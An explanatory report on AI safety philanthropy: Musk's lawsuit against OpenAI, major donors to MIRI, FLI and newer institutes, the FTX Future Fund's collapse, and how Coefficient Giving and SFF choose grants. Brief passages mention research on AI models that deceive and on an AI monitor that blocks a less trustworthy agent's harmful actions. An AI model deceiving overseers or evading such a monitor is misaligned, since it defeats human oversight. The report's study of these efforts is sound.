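Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In January 2026 a judge refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, as Law360 reported. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began in April, which left two main claims. One was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, meaning they had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. The other was that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

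Musk told the court that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman from OpenAI's board. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he also asked for $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust. Other accounts put the sum at $134 billion. Either amount is more than 3,500 times what he gave OpenAI.

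According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also said that he had known about and supported the plans for a for-profit arm, and that he had sued only once OpenAI was a strong competitor to xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm. He objected that Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the nonprofit and had taken stakes worth billions of dollars.

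The emails support both sides. Musk suggested a company in 2015 and wanted to control one in 2017, so it is hard to believe that he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would never have investors. But his 2017 message about paying for somebody else's start-up closely matched his later complaint, and Altman replied to it by praising the nonprofit structure. Musk kept giving for some time afterward. He could argue that Altman's reply had reassured him, and OpenAI could argue that he knew the risk when he continued.

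On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between these accounts. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury decided that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

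Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026). This overstates the decision, because the court did not rule that a charity may do as OpenAI did, and another donor who sued in time could make the same argument. His appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. The dismissal still stood in early December 2026.

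Musk attached precise conditions to his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, including how much it could pay out each year. When he gave $38 million to OpenAI, he relied largely on emails, conversations and a seat on the board. A written agreement could have specified what would happen to his money if OpenAI took investors, and might have given him a claim that did not depend on how a jury interpreted old correspondence. Even so, an agreement covering $38 million would have given him little control over a company that later raised many billions from other people.

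### Safety jobs and the race to build AI

OpenAI became an important employer of safety researchers. It had about one full-time equivalent working on safety in 2016 and 25 in McAleese's 2025 list, including governance staff. Paul Christiano, who won one of the 2015 grants, later joined OpenAI. In 2017 he led a study with colleagues there and at DeepMind on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. The method became a standard way to make language models follow instructions.

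People who left OpenAI have probably created more safety jobs than OpenAI itself. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the applications in 2015, led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. By McAleese's count, Anthropic has more than twice as many technical safety staff as OpenAI. Christiano also left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the model-testing group METR began. Some of these people would have worked on safety anyway, since several were interested in it before OpenAI existed. But OpenAI gave them access to large models, which universities and small nonprofits could not afford to train.

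The same history supports a much less flattering view of the donations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are three of the four companies in Olson's estimate of how many people work on safety, and all three were started by OpenAI's founders or early staff. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google treated it as an emergency and rushed to release a competing product. Christiano's method of training from human judgements had helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, so even OpenAI's safety research contributed to the commercial race. Musk had wanted to prevent Google from controlling AI alone, and within eight years he was running one of several companies competing with it.

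Competition was part of OpenAI's plan from the beginning. In a May 2015 email, Altman proposed building advanced AI before Google did, and Musk wanted a pledge large enough to make OpenAI look like a serious rival. They reasoned that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be someone who cared about safety. The argument's weakness was that rivals could use it too, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI, and Musk made a similar case for xAI.

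The donors can still be blamed for too much. Google owned DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and Google researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017. The donations, about $130 million, were much smaller than DeepMind's budget, and Microsoft's money paid for the models that made OpenAI famous. Altman knew many investors and might have started an ordinary company without donors. The donations probably mattered most in the first two or three years, when OpenAI had nothing to sell and used its charitable mission to recruit people like Sutskever, to whom Google could easily have offered more money.

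On this evidence, the donations did more to speed up AI development than to increase the number of safety researchers. Safety jobs grew by dozens, while the competition that OpenAI intensified now involves companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The world would not necessarily be safer if Google had been left alone. Google might have moved more slowly, but might also have built powerful systems with less public attention and no competitor to compare it with. Open Philanthropy bears less responsibility than Musk for starting the race, because OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the $30 million. The case for that grant depended on whether a board seat could make OpenAI safer, and the events of November 2023 are a reason to doubt that it could.

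Musk's $38 million could instead have paid for about five more rounds of grants like the one in 2015, if there had been enough good researchers to apply. Open Philanthropy had some doubts that there were enough even for one round. The Future of Life Institute had given it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on what the reviewers said, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected.

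## How other donors have started and sustained research institutes

Most AI safety institutes started with much less money than OpenAI. Peter Thiel began supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by offering to match $100,000 of other people's donations, and the nonprofit Timaeus grew out of a six-month project that had raised $143,200. A few institutes received very large sums at once. Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, which had launched a month earlier. Institutes can also lose a donor suddenly, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund did when it failed in 2022.

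### Thiel, Tallinn and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its original purpose was to build a friendly AI that could improve itself, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In February 2005 it moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, led a fundraising drive, matching donations up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

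These sums were small, but so was the institute. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel had offered in the first drive. The institute recovered some of the money through the courts and promoted the intern to chief compliance officer.

Jaan Tallinn started much as Thiel did. In December 2010 he and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives the following totals as of April 2026. Some include money the donor raised from others by matching their gifts.

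| Donor to MIRI | Total given |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.63 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.63 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $0.79 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.41 million |
| Alameda Research | $0.13 million |

Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI almost the same amount directly, but Tallinn also supplied most of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Including the fund's grants, he accounts for up to $5 million of MIRI's funding. The Thiel Foundation gave MIRI less in total than MIRI's budget for 2016 alone. Its support mattered mainly because it came early, when hardly any other wealthy donors were interested.

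Early support also gave the institute time to win over a critic. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the institute with Tallinn in 2011, and in May 2012 he published a long critique that questioned whether its work would produce useful results. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, gave MIRI $500,000, followed by $3.75 million in 2017 and a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy has now given nearly ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation did.

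Cryptocurrency made up much of the rest. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, and five of them made their money in cryptocurrency. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is listed first, ahead of Open Philanthropy. If the list runs from largest to smallest, as the known amounts suggest, this investor has given more than $15.9 million.

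Thiel later lost interest. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, but his foundation has given MIRI less than $500 in the past five years. He has since become openly hostile to Yudkowsky, as the title of Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* indicates. Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop the development of more advanced AI. Losing Thiel's support did MIRI little financial harm because it had larger donors by then. An institute funded only by Thiel would probably have had to change its views or lose its funding.

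Some of MIRI's smaller donors went on to lead AI safety organizations. Buck Shlegeris, who gave $72,684, later led Redwood Research, and Nate Soares, who gave $33,230, became MIRI's president.

### Tallinn as a co-founder

Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave close to $200,000 at the start. Cambridge gave the centre a respected name and access to academic funders who would have been unlikely to support an independent group with the same interests. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10 million for a related Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, with Price as its academic director. Tallinn's much smaller contribution had helped to bring together the people who could apply for that grant.

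In March 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Within a year the institute had organised the Puerto Rico conference and received Elon Musk's $10 million. As at the Cambridge centre, another donor soon gave far more than Tallinn had.

It is hard to say how much credit Tallinn deserves for the later money. Rees was already one of Britain's best-known scientists and Tegmark had a wide network, so they might have found another donor. But Tallinn knew the people working on AI safety from his years of supporting MIRI, and he was willing to pay before either institute had done anything, when a foundation that waited for published results would have had no reason to fund them.

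### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, made by far the largest single gift to an institute in this field, and he made it in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Its creator had sent him half of all the coins for publicity. When their price rose sharply in 2021, Buterin gave a large share to the Future of Life Institute and another to Covid relief in India.

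The institute's endowment that year was $665.8 million, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Nearly all of it must have come from Buterin, since the institute had previously operated on gifts like Musk's. The amount of cash the coins produced is less certain. Few people were buying Shiba Inu in large amounts, so selling a big holding would lower the price, and an estimate based on the market price on the day of the gift would be too high.

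In July 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grant programme with Buterin's money. It set up fellowships in his name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential risks from AI. The fellowships are a direct way to increase the number of researchers, though $25 million is less than 4 percent of the endowment.

The institute's annual grants have remained small. Its grants in 2025 came to about 1 percent of the endowment it had reported for 2021. The reader who predicted $30 million for 2024 had assumed that the institute could sell the coins for $300 million and spend the money over ten years. Another reader doubted that the institute knew how to spend that much.

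Besides making grants, the institute lobbies for laws on AI and has offices in Brussels, London and Washington. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The endowment lets it run such campaigns without first persuading another donor that they are a good idea. Buterin's gift has therefore probably done more so far to support the institute's independence and political work than to increase the number of people doing technical research.

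A gift on this scale depends heavily on luck. Nobody could have planned a research budget around the price of a cryptocurrency created as a joke, and if Buterin had waited a year, the coins would have been worth a fraction as much. He gave MIRI $5.4 million, an amount equal to less than 1 percent of the Future of Life Institute's endowment.

### Open Philanthropy and the university centres

Open Philanthropy could plan ahead because it expected to make grants every year. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it renewed its support in 2021. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both grants lasted long enough for their directors to hire people who would not have left secure jobs for a one-year project.

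The universities supplied buildings, students and academic standing. Georgetown's location in Washington also gave CSET's researchers easy access to officials. However, a university centre usually can't match AI companies' pay or hire as quickly as an independent nonprofit.

Smaller grants can create a research group inside an existing institute. Maksym Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment, and the institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* reports that he received $1 million for his research. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a two-year, $737,000 grant for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to cover research on how AI models work, course materials and a mentoring programme. That is about $370,000 a year, which might support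 a few junior researchers but not a new institute.

### Coefficient Giving's large grants of 2026

By 2026 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was giving single organisations more than it had once given the entire field in a year. It made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks that year, some of them to nonprofits it had long supported. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years together. Epoch's annual income from the foundation, which averaged less than $8.5 million over those years, will be well over twice as high. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on data and tests of AI models, and start new programmes on the economics of AI.

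Coefficient Giving encouraged some of these organisations to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. This is unusual, because charities normally ask their main funder for more than they expect to get. It also makes the funder partly responsible if an institute grows too fast.

Resolution received the largest grant. Geoffrey Irving launched it as Sequent in June 2026, with colleagues from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute and researchers from Timaeus. They wanted to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Even with 40, Resolution would be one of the largest employers on McAleese's 2025 list of technical organisations, where the biggest had 50.

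Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution aims to find reasons to expect that it will behave safely. Its founders think that AI companies mostly test systems and fix the problems they find, which gives little evidence of how a system will behave in situations nobody can test. They plan to work on several theories at once, including singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that the Timaeus researchers use to study how neural networks change during training. This theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Irving's team had worked on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, and the founders hope that this work can help define the behaviour to aim for.

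The founders gave several reasons for starting one big organisation instead of several small ones. AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who lack strong security, and a large institute can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders also intend to automate much of their research, which takes a lot of computing, and they expected one large organisation to raise the money more easily. They chose not to join an AI company because they might find that alignment is harder than people hope, and they thought it would be easier to say so publicly from outside.

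According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. But the foundation already knew the founders, having given Timaeus $3.5 million the year before. Resolution will receive $108 million in any case, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The guaranteed part alone is almost as much as McAleese's total for the whole field in 2024. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) compares the full sum with Musk's support for OpenAI, which was about a quarter as large.

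The conditional part is a sensible protection for the donor, because promising 80 good researchers is much easier than finding them. Resolution's founders acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that the institute might hire people other new organisations need. They also don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so the institute may reduce the opportunities for newcomers. The founding team came from two groups that already worked on alignment, so the grant began by moving existing researchers rather than adding new ones. Resolution is meant to pass on part of the money to outside projects, which may offset this a little.

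Jacob Tsimerman's institute is designed to bring people from other fields into AI safety. Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in September that he would be the scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which had an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The foundation approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him.

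The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to learn about AI safety and work with engineers in the field. It will run seminars and working groups like a university department, but it has no parent university. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman intends to publish some results as lecture notes or blog posts because academic review is too slow. He told the magazine that he would be happy if someone else solved the problem first.

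It is too early to judge the plan. Thirty professors working for one semester are equivalent to perhaps 15 full-time researchers for a year, and most of them will presumably return to their universities afterwards. The grant will have been good value if even five stay in the field or start directing their doctoral students towards it. If they return to their old subjects, it will have achieved little more than an interesting conference would. Twelve days was enough to establish that Tsimerman is an outstanding mathematician, but probably not to find out how many of his colleagues would change fields.

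The foundation now looks for founders as well as waiting for them to apply. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations from a list of ideas it wants to fund. According to Manifund, the grants range from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders work at frontier AI companies.

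### Timaeus and the value of a first grant

Timaeus began in the summer of 2023, when Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for money to spend six months testing a new way of studying neural networks. They suspected that a network's internal structure forms in sudden shifts during training, and that researchers could understand the finished network better by watching those shifts. They wrote in their Manifund application that they had no other funding, though they had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme.

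Four people whom Manifund had given budgets to spend on AI safety contributed a total of $143,200. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS, so he knew much more about Hoogland's ability than an application could have shown. Hoogland's team announced Timaeus in October 2023 and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn. Its finances were still precarious, and in a later request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team sought to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Timaeus received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and in June 2026 it announced that it would merge into Resolution.

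Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus's first donors as if they had invested in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20 percent of Resolution's grant, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is about 53, so the first $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its grants of this kind.

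This calculation is too generous, even as an analogy. When a start-up raises more money, its earlier investors own a smaller share of it. If new donors had bought 20 percent of Timaeus in each of the next three years, the first donors would have kept 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of their original share. Their stake would be worth about $3.9 million, which no longer covers Manifund's other grants. The 20 percent credit is also a guess, as Manifund recognises, and the calculation measures how much money Timaeus attracted rather than what it discovered.

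Jesse Richardson, who worked at Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding even without the first grant. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, he explains that the grant's main benefit was to let the team start several months earlier and with more security. Hoogland agreed that it saved months, and added that the public grant showed other funders who supported the work and why. He was pretty sure this helped him get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though he has good reason to speak well of his first donors.

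Funding a few months of work can still be worthwhile. One grant of $143,200 supported a small team when its members might otherwise have taken other jobs, and the work produced papers and talks at three leading AI companies. Manifund describes a smaller grant, of $7,200 in October 2023, that paid the philosopher Rob Long for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems and has raised more than $2 million.

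These are Manifund's best results, chosen after the fact from several years of grants, so they do not show how an average small grant turns out. Manifund's money also came earlier in some cases than in others. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received $335,000 through Manifund in 2023 and has grown to about 40 people. But it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and would almost certainly exist without Manifund.

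### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes, including about $20 million for AI safety. By August the AI safety total had reached about $32 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

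In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had secretly used their deposits elsewhere. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

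Grantees still waiting for money had to do without it, even if they had already hired people or turned down other jobs, and those who had been paid might have to give the money back. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's new managers recover some of the payments it made before it collapsed, to repay its creditors. Payments from the last 90 days are easier to recover, which roughly matches McAleese's decision to leave out grants from August onwards. In cases of fraud the managers can go back two years or more, so grantees paid in the spring were also at risk.

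Effective Ventures, a group of charities that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to return $26.8 million, all the money it had received from FTX and related sources in 2022. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's new managers also investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. A charity facing a possible claim has to pay lawyers and keep money in reserve for a settlement, which leaves less for research.

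MIRI was much less exposed. Its donor list shows $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, less than 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy had given it.

Other donors could replace only part of the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for support, but it also paused most new commitments in the same areas while it worked out how much stricter to be. Much of Moskovitz's wealth was in technology shares, which had also fallen that year. If an institute received half its money from FTX and half from Open Philanthropy, both its donors were in difficulty in the same month, even though they would have seemed independent.

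Even careful grantees could hardly have prevented this, since professional investors with far more staff had examined FTX and missed the fraud. A grantee could reasonably have asked for the money in advance instead of in instalments, but the bankruptcy managers could demand that money back. Having several donors whose wealth came from different sources was better protection.

### LawZero and institutes with several donors

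Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, started LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from several donors. They included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for many individual donors. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. It could check the actions a less trustworthy AI agent was about to take and block any that seemed likely to cause harm.

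Bengio's reputation helps explain why several donors gave money at the start. MIRI took more than a decade to attract large donors, and Timaeus had to show results before it received its first million. A famous founder can raise large sums without a long wait or early results, as Tsimerman did, although his institute opened with one funder.

LawZero's donors overlap more than the list suggests. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose money came mostly from Buterin. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* shows that FAR.AI, whose commitments for 2025 were about as large as LawZero's, depends on several of the same people. Both institutes rely on at least three separate fortunes, made at Facebook, Google and Skype, so neither would necessarily close if one disappeared. But a sharp fall in the value of technology companies would leave all these donors with less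 to give.

An institute with five donors is still fragile if one of them pays for most of its staff. Resolution is one of the richest institutes in the field but the most fragile in this respect, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder. Its founders hope to raise money from several sources once they have results, and they expect that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic shareholders may soon have much more to give.

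## How funders choose which research to pay for

Coefficient Giving's staff find and investigate most of the projects they fund. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about a dozen advisers score the applicants, and software turns the scores into grants. Other funders give a trusted person a budget and let that person decide alone. An applicant may wait five days for an answer from BlueDot Impact but more than six months for money from SFF. The faster procedures save time partly because fewer people check each decision. Having fewer checks is a bigger risk in a small field, where the people choosing grants often know the applicants.

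### Coefficient Giving's investigators

Coefficient Giving invites some applications, but its staff shape much of what they fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that they often rework the proposals they receive, and that they renew earlier grants with the aim of expanding the best performers. They also look for gaps in the field and help create organisations to fill them. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, which a member of the technical AI safety team wrote after a year in the job, rejects the idea that grantmakers mostly sort through a pile of proposals.

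At Coefficient Giving, one investigator takes charge of each potential grant. Applicants explain what problems they expect, how they would deal with them, and what they would do with grants of different sizes. The funder says an investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Investigations of complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. An investigator who thinks the case is strong writes it up and asks for conditional approval, which under the standard procedure comes from a manager and senior leadership.

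In 2026 Coefficient Giving reduced the number of people who have to agree to a grant. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff also shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. In one fast case under the new procedure, the foundation approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days.

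Requiring fewer approvals can save good grants that a longer chain of approval would have stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approver accepts 90 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones. If three approvers judge independently and all must agree, those rates fall to about 73 percent and 3 percent. A foundation that mainly worries about missing good projects may reasonably prefer one approver. The case for three is stronger when a bad grant could do serious damage, for example by paying for research that helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

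Three approvers who read the same write-up do not judge independently. If the investigator has overlooked a serious flaw, all three will probably miss it. Because almost everything depends on the investigator, three approvers give less protection than the calculation suggests. Removing two of them therefore also loses less protection than it suggests.

That is a weakness when the investigator helped to design the project. A grantmaker who has spotted a gap, found a founder and encouraged a larger budget will find it hard to conclude that the project is a bad idea. The approver may be the only other person at the foundation who has to consider whether the project is a bad idea.

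Outsiders can rarely check funders' reasoning. Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant years ago and created an abbreviated approval process for small "discretionary" grants. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants in databases but makes exceptions where publication could put somebody at risk. A database entry that gives a recipient and an amount is much less useful than the explanation Open Philanthropy published for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which let readers judge later whether the board seat that came with it had been worthwhile.

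### How the S-process turns scores into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes most of its grants through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps. SFF appoints evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. For each applicant, a recommender specifies a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of each further dollar. The curve normally slopes downwards, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most. Jaan Tallinn, who funded the 2025 round, drew similar curves for the recommenders to express how much of his money he wanted each to direct.

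*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains how the curves become grants. Everyone takes turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that point. Each person's money moves the applicant further along everyone else's curve, so the others become less keen to add more.

The numbers in this example are invented. The funder trusts two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, equally and gives each $300,000 to allocate. No applicant can use more than $300,000. Each score is the value of a dollar within an applicant's first, second or third $100,000, regardless of who pays.

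| Applicant | Ruth's scores | Omar's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fellowship | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Ruth and Omar take turns in small steps, so they spend at the same rate:

1. Ruth gives her first $200,000 to the lab, where her money is worth 10 and then 8. Omar gives his first $200,000 to the policy group, at 9 and then 7.
2. The fellowship is now the best use of money for both of them. Ruth scores it 7, against 6 for more money to the lab, and Omar scores it 6, against 5 for the policy group. They give it $50,000 each.
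3. The fellowship's next dollar is worth only 5 to Ruth and 4 to Omar, so they return to their favourites. The lab and the policy group each get another $50,000.

The lab and the policy group each get $250,000, and the fellowship gets $100,000. Ruth thinks the policy group is worthless, but it gets as much as the lab, which both recommenders like. A recommender can block an applicant only by persuading the others to lower their scores.

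This suits a funder who wants to back unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but it also lets one person's bad judgement get an organisation funded. SFF partly corrects for this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everybody else's. If the software spent the $600,000 using only the average of Ruth's and Omar's scores, the lab would get $300,000, the fellowship $200,000 and the policy group $100,000.

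In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three groups, or tracks, and 30 of the 88 grants came entirely from one track. MIRI received $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that many recommenders thought the organisation was moderately good. A track may have given an organisation nothing because others had already funded it, not because its recommenders disliked it.

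*Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) points out that the usual methods of reviewing science proposals leave unstated what reviewers are trying to maximise. The S-process requires reviewers to state it. A recommender's curve shows whether they think a proposal deserves $50,000 or $5 million, which a rating of "excellent" does not.

### Ways to exploit the scores

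Recommenders in the S-process can sometimes get a result they prefer by scoring dishonestly. Suppose Ruth pretends that the fellowship is worthless and scores it zero. She then gives all her money to the lab, and Omar pays the fellowship's whole $100,000. The lab gets $300,000, the fellowship still gets $100,000 and the policy group falls to $200,000. This result is better by Ruth's true scores than the one she would have got by scoring honestly. Recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their scores during the round, which should make this trick harder to hide. It is also harder to plan with a dozen recommenders than with two.

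Applicants can gain by asking for more money than they need. In earlier rounds, recommenders defined a curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bent between the two. If the curve is a straight line and an applicant can use $200,000, the dollar after the first $100,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar. If the applicant persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, the same dollar is worth three quarters as much as the first, so the applicant is more likely to get the $200,000 it wanted.

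SFF gives another advantage to applicants who accept matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give too. In 2025, its software raised these applicants' scores because their grants would bring in outside money. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. They can reduce an organisation's dependence on Tallinn, but they also favour groups that are good at fundraising. MIRI had to find matching donations to receive $1.392 million of its $1.607 million recommendation.

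The recommenders' attention is also limited. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them only to skim each eligible application, so an unfamiliar applicant depends on someone noticing the application and deciding to look further. A round takes six to eight months.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's 2026 main round was its largest. SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, having expected to give $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn provided $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

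| Source of recommendations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $10.40 million |
| Total | $34.33 million | $63.13 million |

In both years, SFF had estimated only $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, which would have badly misled any applicant who dismissed the track as too small. The track's name does not reliably indicate what its recommenders fund, because all recommenders can fund applicants from any track. In 2025, only $1.11 million went to applications that aimed at freedom alone. The totals mainly reflect which recommenders' judgement the funders trusted.

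According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave more than it had predicted in every main round from the second half of 2022 to 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026. Funders can give more after they have seen the applications, which may be part of the reason. This flexibility is sensible for them but makes it hard for an institute to plan.

The 2026 round also had serious problems. Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organises SFF's grants. According to Manifund, he acknowledged in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company also declined to process some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it will not recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI, or work with people who spread messages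 advocating violence.

The company can refuse a high-scoring proposal if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit, and in 2026 it asked other organisations for advice on the disputed cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that nine organisations agreed to help. The company asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. Their opinions are not binding, although the company at first mistakenly told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants.

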